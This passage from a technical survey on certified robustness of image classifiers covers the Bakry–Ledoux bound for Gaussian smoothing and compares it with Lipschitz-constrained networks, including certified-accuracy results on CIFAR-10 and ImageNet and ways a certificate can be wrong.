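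Shenfeld and van Handel (2017), in *The equality cases of the Ehrhard-Borell inequality*, measure time by the variance, so their constant is t^(−1/2). They cite the bound as known and use it in another proof. Bouyrie (2017), in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator*, also restates the inequality, credits it to Bakry and Ledoux, and notes that it makes Φ⁻¹(p) Lipschitz.

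None of these works is about classifiers, which may be why machine learning researchers know the result better from the 2019 papers. Brau and colleagues, for example, credit it to a lemma from the machine learning literature. The inequality is due to Bakry and Ledoux, and the later papers added elementary proofs and applied it to certified robustness.

### The heat-flow proof

Smoothing with variance σ² gives the same result as smoothing with variance σ² − r and then again with variance r. The proof applies the function I between these two rounds and tracks how the result changes as r grows.

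Write P_r h for the average of a function h over Gaussian noise of variance r, so that p = P_{σ²} f. Fix an input x and define

A(r) = P_r( I(P_{σ²−r} f) ) evaluated at x

At r = 0 all the smoothing comes before I, so A(0) = I(p(x)). At r = σ² all of it comes after I, so A(σ²) = E[I(f(x + ε))]. The right side of the Bakry–Ledoux inequality is therefore the total decrease in A² as r goes from 0 to σ². It remains to show that A² always decreases at a rate of at least ‖∇p(x)‖₂².

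Let q = P_{σ²−r} f be the function after the first round of smoothing.

1. Differentiate A. Raising r adds smoothing after I and removes the same amount before it, so the heat equation gives A′ = ½P_r(ΔI(q) − I′(q)Δq). By the chain rule, ΔI(q) = I′(q)Δq + I″(q)‖∇q‖₂². The terms with Δq cancel, which leaves A′ = ½P_r(I″(q)‖∇q‖₂²).
2. Use the identity I·I″ = −1. Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), the derivative of I at p is −Φ⁻¹(p), and differentiating again gives −1/I(p). The rate of change of A² is 2AA′, which now equals −P_r(I(q)) · P_r(‖∇q‖₂²/I(q)).
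3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the form E[Y] · E[X²/Y] ≥ (E[X])², with X = ‖∇q‖₂ and Y = I(q). It follows that A² falls at a rate of at least (P_r‖∇q‖₂)².
4. Compare this average with the gradient of p. On flat space, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average length is at least the length of their average. Hence P_r‖∇q‖₂ ≥ ‖∇p(x)‖₂.
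5. Add up the fall. The rate is at least ‖∇p(x)‖₂² for every r between 0 and σ², so the total fall is at least σ²‖∇p(x)‖₂².

The proof divides by I(q), which could be very close to zero. Bakry and colleagues therefore start with functions whose values stay a small distance away from 0 and 1, and the general case follows by letting that distance shrink to zero. The base classifier needn't be smooth, because q is smooth for every r below σ².

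The function I suits this argument because its second derivative is −1/I, as step 3 requires. A similar argument with p log p in place of I gives a weaker bound, ‖∇p‖₂ ≤ p√(2 log(1/p))/σ. Bakry and colleagues credit Hino with noticing that an inequality of this kind makes √(log(1/p)) Lipschitz, an observation that was one of the starting points of their paper. For rare classes, the logarithmic bound is nearly as tight as the one from I. At p = 0.01 the two bounds are 0.030/σ and 0.027/σ, and at p = 0.5 they are 0.59/σ and 0.40/σ.

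### A stronger bound for soft classifiers

For a hard classifier, I(f) is zero everywhere because I(0) = I(1) = 0. The extra term in the Bakry–Ledoux inequality then vanishes, and the inequality reduces to the usual gradient bound. If f lies strictly between 0 and 1 on some region of positive volume, the extra term is positive. Dividing by I(p)² puts the improvement on the probit scale:

‖∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) · √(1 − (E[I(f(x + ε))]/I(p(x)))²)

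The fraction inside the square root lies between 0 and 1, since I is concave and the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average.

The simplest check uses a base classifier that returns 0.9 for every input. Smoothing doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero. Both I(p) and the average of I(f) equal I(0.9), so the right side of the inequality is zero too. The usual bound still allows a gradient of 0.175/σ.

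The table compares this classifier with three others in one dimension. For the other three, it gives the gradient at x = 0, where p = 0.5. All entries are in units of 1/σ.

| Base classifier | True gradient of p | Bakry–Ledoux bound | Usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Ramp Φ(x/σ) | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.399 |
| Step from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.319 | 0.358 | 0.399 |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

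The new bound is exact for the ramp. More generally, if f(x) = Φ(x/τ) with width τ, smoothing gives Φ(x/√(σ² + τ²)), and the bound equals the slope of this smoothed function at every point. Bouyrie notes that equality holds only when Φ⁻¹(f) is linear. In the proof, Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality if the probit score of q has the same slope everywhere, and step 4 does if all the gradients point the same way. A linear probit score meets both conditions. The hard step function is the limit of the ramp as τ goes to zero.

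The step from 0.1 to 0.9 isn't linear on the probit scale, and there the inequality recovers only about half of the possible improvement.

A certificate that uses the stronger bound must average the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, because counting votes turns f into a hard classifier. One can estimate the averages of both f and I(f) from the same noisy copies. But the bound applies at a single point, and the average of I(f) may fall as the input moves, so a certified radius also needs a lower limit on that average along the path.

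The Lipschitz bound also gives a lower bound on the average of I(f) near x. Since I(f) lies between 0 and 0.399, dividing it by 0.399 gives another soft classifier, and the Lipschitz bound limits how fast that classifier's average changes. If p(x) = 0.9 and the average of I(f) at x is 0.12, out of a possible 0.175, applying the limits on p and on the average of I(f) together numerically raises the one-class radius from 1.28σ to about 1.34σ. The gain is small because the guaranteed average of I(f) shrinks quickly with distance, while I(p) grows as p falls towards ½.

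### A direct proof with the probit score

We can also get the Lipschitz bound by writing the heat equation in terms of the probit score. Let w = Φ⁻¹(p), so that p = Φ(w), and let s = σ² be the variance. The chain rule gives

∂p/∂s = φ(w) ∂w/∂s and Δp = φ(w)(Δw − w‖∇w‖₂²)

Substituting these into ∂p/∂s = ½Δp and dividing by φ(w) gives an equation for w alone:

∂w/∂s = ½(Δw − w‖∇w‖₂²)

*The Borell-Ehrhard Game* (van Handel, 2016) writes this equation with time running backwards and credits it to Christer Borell. Borell used it to prove Ehrhard's inequality, which compares the Gaussian probabilities of two sets with the probability of the set formed by averaging their points.

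For the hard step in one dimension, w = x/√s. Its second derivative is zero, and both sides of the equation equal −x/(2s^(3/2)).

The Lipschitz bound concerns the slope of w, so let v = ‖∇w‖₂². Differentiating the equation for w gives

∂v/∂s = ½Δv − ‖∇²w‖² − w∇w·∇v − v²

where ‖∇²w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives of w. This sum appears because ½Δv equals ∇w·∇(Δw) + ‖∇²w‖², a standard identity named after Salomon Bochner. Dropping it gives

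∂v/∂s ≤ ½Δv − w∇w·∇v − v²

At a point where v is largest, ∇v is zero and Δv is at most zero, so v falls there at a rate of at least v². The maximum of v therefore falls at least as fast as the solution of y′ = −y², which is

y(s) = 1/(s + 1/y(0))

However large y(0) is, y(s) is below 1/s. Therefore v is at most 1/s = 1/σ², and the probit score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The quadratic term −v² explains why the base classifier's steepness hardly matters. For σ = 0.5, the limit on the slope after smoothing is 2. If the probit score of f has a maximum slope of 10, smoothing reduces it to at most 1.96. A maximum slope of 100 is reduced to at most 1.9996, and a maximum slope of 2 to at most 1.41.

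In general, if the probit score of f is Lipschitz with constant 1/τ, then the probit score of p is Lipschitz with constant 1/√(σ² + τ²). This is the same bound as for a hard classifier smoothed first at noise level τ and then at σ.

The only term this proof drops is ‖∇²w‖², which is zero everywhere only if w is linear, as it is for half-space classifiers.

### The conditions for the comparison

The argument about the maximum of v has two gaps. For a hard classifier, w is infinite at s = 0, so there is no finite starting value. The input space is also unbounded, so v might have no maximum and only approach its supremum far from the origin.

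To fill the first gap, we can replace f by δ + (1 − 2δ)f for a small δ > 0, then smooth it with a Gaussian of small variance η before running the heat equation. The resulting function lies between δ and 1 − δ and has bounded derivatives of every order, so w and its derivatives are also bounded. Van Handel makes the same kind of assumption when he works with the equation for w.

We can close the second gap by subtracting a tiny multiple of √(1 + ‖x‖₂²) from v. The difference has a maximum because v is bounded and the subtracted term grows without limit. At this maximum, ∇v is nearly zero and Δv is at most slightly positive, with errors that vanish as the multiple shrinks. This step requires w∇w to be bounded.

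The comparison now gives v ≤ 1/(σ² − η) for the modified classifier. As δ and η go to zero, its smoothed probability tends to that of f at every input. The Lipschitz inequality for any two fixed inputs therefore holds in the limit with constant 1/σ.

An approximation of this kind proves the inequality but doesn't identify every case of equality, since a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. Shenfeld and van Handel wanted to find every case of equality in the Ehrhard–Borell inequality, so they worked directly with the original functions at times above zero and used the Lipschitz bound to control the probit score there.

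### Gaussian isoperimetry and its reverse

An isoperimetric problem is to find the shape of a given size with the smallest boundary. In the plane the answer is a disc, and on the surface of a sphere it is a circular cap. In the Gaussian version, the size of a region is the probability that the noise lands in it, and each piece of the boundary is weighted by the noise density there. Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson showed in the 1970s that half-spaces have the smallest weighted boundary. A region with probability p under noise of level σ therefore has a weighted boundary of at least I(p)/σ.

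Caps on a sphere in N dimensions turn into half-spaces as N grows. As Bouyrie recounts, if we pick a random point on such a sphere with radius √(N − 1) and look at only a few of its coordinates, their distribution approaches a standard Gaussian in the same limit.

This inequality gives a lower limit on the boundary, while the Lipschitz bound needs an upper limit on the gradient. Suppose that f is a hard classifier whose "yes" region has a reasonably smooth boundary. At each point of the boundary, draw an arrow perpendicular to it, pointing into the region, with a length equal to the noise density there. The weighted boundary is the sum of the arrows' lengths, and ∇p is their vector sum. Gaussian isoperimetry and the Bakry–Ledoux inequality place I(p)/σ between the two:

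length of the vector sum ≤ I(p)/σ ≤ sum of the lengths

For a half-space, all the arrows point the same way and the three quantities are equal. For the slab centred on x with p = 0.9, the boundary is two parallel planes whose arrows cancel, so the vector sum is 0, while I(p)/σ is 0.175/σ and the lengths add up to 0.206/σ. Isoperimetry alone can't prove the Lipschitz bound, because the gradient can be either large or zero when the boundary is large.

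Bakry and colleagues compare the two inequalities for changes of finite size. By the Lipschitz bound, moving the input by a distance r raises p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). By Gaussian isoperimetry, thickening the "yes" region by r on all sides raises p to at least the same value. For the slab with p = 0.90 and r = 0.5σ, moving the input straight towards one boundary lowers p to 0.86, while thickening the slab raises it to 0.968. The shared bound, which is the value for a half-space, is 0.963.

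Soft classifiers have a similar pair of inequalities. If f is smooth, form the vector (I(f), σ∇f) at each noisy copy of x. Then

length of the average vector ≤ I(p) ≤ average length of the vectors

The left inequality is the Bakry–Ledoux bound with its terms rearranged. Sergey Bobkov proved the right inequality first for a single coin toss, then for many tosses, and finally for Gaussian noise using the central limit theorem. Bakry and Ledoux then proved both inequalities with heat flow. For the ramp Φ(x/σ), all the vectors point in the same direction, so both inequalities hold with equality.

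The heat-flow proof also works on curved spaces whose curvature is at least K. The Lipschitz constant is then 1/√σ(t) with σ(t) = (e^{2Kt} − 1)/K, so positive curvature makes it smaller. With K = 1 and t = 0.125, for example, it is 1.88 instead of 2. Only step 4 of the proof changes, because curvature affects how fast heat flow flattens gradients. *On gradient bounds for the heat kernel on the Heisenberg group* (Bakry, Baudoin and colleagues, 2008) explains that this flattening rate is equivalent to the lower limit on the curvature.

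## How does smoothing compare with building a Lipschitz network?

Gaussian smoothing gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant by averaging over noise. A Lipschitz network has constrained layers that give the network itself a known constant without noise. Both methods divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant to get a certified radius. They differ in how much computation they need, which networks they allow and what can make a certificate wrong.

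### How to certify a Lipschitz network

A neural network applies one layer after another. If the first layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the second by at most a factor of 3, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 6. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore gives an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

A linear layer computes Wx + b from its input x. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W and the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and has Lipschitz constant 1.

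Suppose the list of class scores F(x) is L-Lipschitz as a single vector, with top class A and runner-up B. The prediction can't change within a distance of

R = (F_A(x) − F_B(x)) / (√2·L)

The smallest change to the score vector that closes the margin lowers A's score and raises B's by the same amount t. This shrinks the margin by 2t and moves the vector by √2·t. Since the vector can move by at most L per unit of distance, the margin can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of distance. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, for example, the radius is 0.34/√2 ≈ 0.24.

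The product of the layer constants can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each has norm 2 and the product is 4. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small. Delattre and colleagues note that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers instead design layers for which the product is a good bound.

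### An orthogonal layer in detail

A linear layer is orthogonal if its weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I. All the singular values of W then equal 1, so the layer preserves distances exactly, as does any chain of such layers.

Ordinary training would destroy this property, because a gradient step changes each entry of W separately. Brau and colleagues describe a way around this that uses the matrix exponential:

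1. Let training adjust an unconstrained square matrix θ.
2. Form A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A.
3. Use W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … as the layer's weights.

The matrix W = exp(A) is always orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric, because WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. In two dimensions, A has only one free number a, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a, so the layer remains a rotation whatever value a takes during training.

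Computing this exponential for large matrices is slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it at each training step by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. For the smallest steps, they keep only the first three terms of the exponential's series. The truncation can stretch some directions by up to about two parts in ten million per step, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

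The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image, which most image networks do with convolutions. LipNeXt instead shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some up, some down, some left and some right, and pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances. Shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions that preserve distances while acting on one channel at a time with a kernel that is small compared with the image. (Hu and colleagues state this for every kernel size, but it fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve distances on a ring of three pixels.) Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

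LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This can reduce the distance between two points but never increase it.

### Other constructions and how to train them

Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where they impose the constraint. The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between WᵀW and I, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. LipNeXt belongs to a recent group that builds the constraint into the training step. Most others compute constrained weights from free parameters, as the exponential does:

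- Spectral normalization divides W by an estimate of its largest singular value.
- The Cayley transform turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one with a matrix inverse instead of an exponential.
- BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, uses reflections, which reverse some directions and leave the others unchanged.
- AOL rescales the columns of W so that its norm is at most 1.
- CPL and SLL combine a linear layer, its activation and a shortcut connection into one block with constant 1.

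*Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, collects many of these layers and reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

A known Lipschitz constant L doesn't guarantee useful radii, because the margins may be tiny, so training has to reward large margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced one popular method, GloRo, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). It adds a "not robust" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the desired radius. The top class beats this extra class exactly when the certified radius exceeds ε, so ordinary training for accuracy also trains for robustness.

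### The two certificates side by side

Brau and colleagues derive the smoothing radius from the same principle. Each probit score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the difference between two scores changes by at most 2/σ.

| | Lipschitz network | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | F_A and F_B | Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) |
| Fastest change in the margin | √2·L | 2/σ |
| Radius | (F_A − F_B)/(√2·L) | (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2/σ) |
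| Source of the constant | Design of the layers | Noise level |
| Source of the scores | One run of the network | Thousands of noisy runs |

The divisors differ because L bounds the rate of change of the whole score vector, while 1/σ bounds each probit score's rate of change separately. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the second probit score is the negative of the first. When one falls by t, the other rises by t, and the pair moves by √2·t as a vector. The pair therefore has a Lipschitz constant of √2/σ, and substituting this for L in the divisor √2·L gives 2/σ.

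Using 1/σ for L would make the radius √2 times too large. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the margin between the probit scores is 2.56, and dividing by 4 gives the correct radius of 0.64. Using 1/σ for L would mean dividing by 2.83 instead, which gives 0.91, but a half-space classifier with these probabilities changes its prediction at a distance of 0.64.

With many classes, it is better to bound each probit score separately than to bound the whole vector of scores. If all we know is that each of 1,000 scores is 1/σ-Lipschitz, the best Lipschitz bound for the vector is √1000/σ. The resulting radius would be 22 times smaller than the one we get by bounding the difference between two scores directly, which is 2/σ-Lipschitz.

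Considering one pair of classes at a time can also increase a network's radius. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) multiply the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the last layer's rows for A and B. In a two-class network whose last two rows have length 1 and meet at an angle of 60°, this difference has length 1. The general formula would instead use √2 times the last layer's norm, which comes to about 1.73.

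A limit on the whole output vector has an advantage when a network makes many predictions at once, as in semantic segmentation, where it assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes a radius for each pixel from its margin. To change the predicted classes of several pixels, a perturbation has to move the output vector far enough to change all of them, so its squared length must be at least the sum of their squared radii. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 1 can change the classes of at most 100 pixels, regardless of image size. Separate 1/σ bounds on each pixel's probit scores don't provide this shared limit.

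### Which models and functions each method allows

Smoothing provides a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the base classifier's design, so it works with unmodified transformers and even with models whose weights are secret. Building a Lipschitz network does restrict the design, and currently rules out attention, the main component of transformers. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

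In another respect, smoothing is the more restrictive method. Every probit score is 1/σ-Lipschitz, but most 1/σ-Lipschitz functions aren't probit scores. For example, |x|/σ isn't one, because it has a corner at 0 and probit scores are smooth everywhere. More complicated base classifiers can't approach this function either, because if a sequence of smoothed probabilities converges at every input, the limit is also the Gaussian average of some f. If a probit score's slope reaches 1/σ at any point, the score must come from a half-space classifier and is therefore linear everywhere.

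Lipschitz networks don't have this limitation. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that certain designs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded region. One such function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, for which the certified radius equals the true one. In the slab example, the smoothed prediction first changes at 1.64σ, but smoothing certifies only 1.28σ. A Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary could in principle certify almost the full 1.64σ.

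### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), while papers on smoothing use radii of 0.25, 0.5 and larger.

The strongest recent smoothing results use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It cleans each noisy copy in one step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The two networks together form the base classifier, so the 1/σ bound applies as before. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned images can differ considerably from the originals because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They search for noise that makes the classifier mislabel the cleaned image, and train the classifier on those cases.

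| Radius | LipNeXt, 512M parameters | BRONet, 68M parameters | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 92.7% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| 0.14 | 81.7% | 78.3% | |
| 0.25 | | | 69.6% |
| 0.28 | 68.6% | 67.4% | |
| 0.42 | 55.8% | 54.5% | |
| 0.50 | | | 62.8% |
| 0.75 | | | 54.6% |
| 1.00 | | | 46.6% |

Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so we can compare the columns despite their different radii. At 0.42, the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report, the smoothed classifier certifies at least 62.8%, against 55.8% for LipNeXt. At 0.14, the smallest, it certifies at most 75.2%, its ordinary accuracy, against 81.7% for LipNeXt. Other smoothed classifiers do better than this one at small radii. At 0.25, the older adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues certifies 74.9%, more than the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

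Both Lipschitz networks in the table were trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. Without these images, LipNeXt's best result at radius 0.14 was 73.2%, from a network with 256 million parameters, and BRONet's was 70.6%. The smoothing method uses its diffusion model inside the classifier instead of using it to generate training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested the smoothing method on only 500 images, so their percentages have a margin of error of about four points.

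Lin and colleagues report up to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1, where L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This is easier to achieve than the same result at an L2 radius of 1, because a perturbation of L1 length 1 has L2 length at most 1 and usually much less. Their radius also doesn't account for all of the method's approximation error.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

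On ImageNet, smoothing does far better than Lipschitz networks. The table includes a second smoothing result, a fixed-noise baseline from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with σ = 0.5. That paper's main method chooses a noise level for each input, but the baseline did better at both radii shown.

| Method | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
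| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% | | |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | | |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2B | 41.0% | | | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, fixed-noise baseline | 857M | 74.4% | | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 639M | 79% | | 74% | 64% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so its margin of error at radius 1 is about nine points. The improvement from 59% to 64% over the usual way of fine-tuning the classifier is a difference of five images. But the gap to 22.4% is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

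Part of the gap is because the smoothing results start from large networks that other researchers had already trained, including transformers, whereas a Lipschitz network has to learn everything under its constraint. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each radius. One pass through ImageNet took the 2-billion-parameter model about 18 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

Hu and colleagues present larger networks as the way to improve certified accuracy. In tests with 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper stopped helping after 64 layers. More training data may reduce the need for size, since BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of a LipNeXt model more than twenty times its size. Brau and colleagues cite work in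 which doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Cost per input

A Lipschitz network certifies an input in one run. The smoothing results above require running the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that this took an average of 14 seconds per input on one RTX 4090 GPU. At that rate, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 39 hours, which is why many smoothing papers test only a few hundred.

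Massena and colleagues compared the two methods on segmentation. Their Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster than smoothing and gave comparable certificates. It certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second. An earlier smoothing method for the same task needed about 20 minutes per image.

### When a certificate can be wrong

A smoothing certificate can be wrong because of sampling error, with probability at most α (usually 0.1%). The actual error rate is usually lower, because a certificate based on a confidence limit that is slightly too high is still correct when the true radius is well above the certified one.

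Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable where security is critical, and say that lowering it takes many more samples. But when the vote is unanimous, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius.

The certificate of a Lipschitz network has no sampling error, but its accuracy depends on the computed value of L. Many programs estimate the spectral norm of each weight matrix W by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW to turn it towards the direction W stretches most. The program then measures how much W stretches this vector. W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low. If L is too low, the certified radius is too large. Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9, and the starting vector points almost entirely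 in the direction that is stretched by 0.9. After five rounds, the estimate is still about 0.90. The same error in each of ten layers would make L just over a third of what it should be.

Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the current matrix, starting with W, by its transpose times itself, then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries. This value is never less than the final matrix's norm, so taking its square root once per round gives an upper bound on ‖W‖. If W has singular values 1 and 0.9, three rounds give a bound of 1.011.

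Tobler and colleagues found three further faults in the published GloRo code:

- **Small weights.** The code miscalculated the constants of networks with small weights. The researchers trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The code then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. The researchers found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of them.
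- **Ties.** When all scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the margin was zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input.
- **Rounding.** For very small weights, floating-point arithmetic, in which computers keep only a fixed number of digits, could produce a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero.

(Brau and colleagues say that the share of images with adversarial perturbations was greater than 98.42%, but 8,682 out of 10,000 is 87%.)

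Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code written in it. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and computes the Lipschitz constants once, before it receives any inputs. The proof covers simple networks of linear layers and ReLU. It treats their scores as exact real numbers, although the networks usually run in floating point.

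Rounding matters more for large networks, which often train with low-precision numbers. LipNeXt uses bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and an orthogonal matrix is generally no longer orthogonal after such rounding. If rounding raised the norm of each of 64 matrices by 0.1%, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would rise by 6.6%, and a radius calculated with L = 1 could be too large by the same proportion. Rounding also affects smoothing, because the 1/σ bound assumes exact Gaussian noise and computers round the noise.

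## Does knowing more about the classifier give a larger radius?

The standard radius is computed for the worst classifier that fits the smoothed probabilities, one whose decision regions are half-spaces. Extra knowledge enlarges the radius only if it rules out this classifier. A Lipschitz constant for the base classifier rules it out because a half-space classifier jumps at its boundary. A small gradient of the smoothed classifier at the input also rules it out, because a half-space classifier has the largest gradient possible for its smoothed probability.

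### A base classifier that can't jump

Suppose that f is soft and L-Lipschitz. By the mirror argument, the rate of change of p along u depends only on f(x + ε) − f(x + ε′), where ε′ is the reflection of ε. This difference is at most 1. The two points are 2|u·ε| apart, so it is now also at most 2L|u·ε|. Writing z for u·ε, we get

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ E[ |z| · min(1, 2L|z|) ] / (2σ²)

A clipped ramp reaches this limit. It is the function ½ + L·u·(t − x) of the noisy input t, cut off at 0 and 1, so it climbs with slope L across a strip of width 1/L centred on x and is flat elsewhere. The gradient of p is the average slope of f over the noise, which here is L times the probability that the noise lands on the strip:

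‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ L · P(|z| ≤ 1/(2L)) = L · erf(1/(2√2·L·σ))

The error function erf(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian lies within √2·t of zero. Delattre and colleagues proved this bound in their 2023 paper.

If L is small, the strip is much wider than the noise, so nearly all the noise falls within it and the bound approaches L. If L is large, the probability of falling within the strip is about its width, 1/L, times the noise density at its centre, 0.40/σ. The bound is L times this probability, so L cancels and leaves 0.40/σ, the sharp constant for smoothing alone. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the strip is 0.25 wide and contains 70% of the noise, so the bound is about 2.8. Smoothing alone gives 3.3 and the network alone gives 4.

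The combination helps most when smoothing alone and the network alone give the same limit, which happens at σ = 1/(L√(2π)), or 0.10 for L = 4. The combined constant is then 21% lower than either limit alone, and the radius is 27% larger.

Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network built to be 5-Lipschitz, at the noise level where the two separate limits are equal. All three columns divide a margin by a Lipschitz constant, without the probit scale.

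| Radius | Network alone | Smoothing, usual constant | Smoothing, combined constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.19 | 33.6% | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 27.2% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| 0.50 | 9.2% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The new constant can't account for all of this improvement. If the last two columns differed only in the constant, every radius would grow by 27%, so the last column at 0.25 would match the previous column at about 0.20. The previous column has 32.0% at 0.19, so it can't have more than that at 0.20, but the last column has 39.1% at 0.25. The two smoothing runs must have differed in some other way. Smoothing took 0.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.004 for the network alone.

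### Adding the smoothed probability

The combined constant still gives a linear bound, which uses the same maximum slope at every value of p. For L = 4, σ = 0.12 and two classes, it gives a larger radius than the ordinary probit formula only when p_A is below about 0.85. At p_A = 0.99, it gives a radius of 0.17, compared with 0.28 from the probit formula.

In their 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues use both facts at once. Among L-Lipschitz functions whose average over the noise is p, they look for the one with the largest gradient. The answer is again a clipped ramp, but one that has slid along u until its average is p. If it starts at position a, measured from x, then

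p = 1 − L ∫ Φ(s/σ) ds, with s running from a to a + 1/L

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ L · (Φ((a + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(a/σ))

Dividing the second line by the Gaussian profile I(p) gives the limit on the slope of the probit score.

The paper's proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from optimal control, but the exchange argument for half-spaces also works with one change. Averaging f over every direction except u leaves a one-dimensional function g that is still L-Lipschitz. If h is the ramp, then h − g is at most zero before the strip, where h is 0, and at least zero after it, where h is 1. On the strip, h climbs as fast as any L-Lipschitz function can, so h − g never decreases there. The difference therefore changes sign only once, at some point c, and E[(u·ε − c)(h − g)] can't be negative. Since h and g have the same average, the gradient for h is at least as large as the gradient for g.

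The same single crossing makes the ramp the worst case for a move of any length. The best possible one-class radius is therefore the distance from x to the middle of the ramp, where the smoothed probability is ½. Delattre and colleagues instead divide the probit score by the slope limit, which gives slightly less if they take the limit at x. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12:

| p | Ordinary radius | Probit score ÷ slope limit at x | Distance to the middle of the ramp |
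|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 | 0.279 | 0.311 | 0.322 |

The gain depends on the product Lσ. With the same L and σ = 0.5, the strip is half a standard deviation wide, and the slope limit at p = 0.5 falls by only 1%.

### Are the Lipschitz constants proved?

The theorem needs a proved constant, and for most networks Delattre and colleagues have only an estimate. They search for a steep spot near each image by gradient ascent. Such a search can miss a steeper spot, so the estimate may be too low and the radius too large. They compare their estimates, for points within 0.15 of an image, with the product of the layers' constants, which is a guaranteed upper bound:

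| Network | Noise in training | Estimate near the image | Product of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (a Lipschitz network) | none | 22 | 37 |
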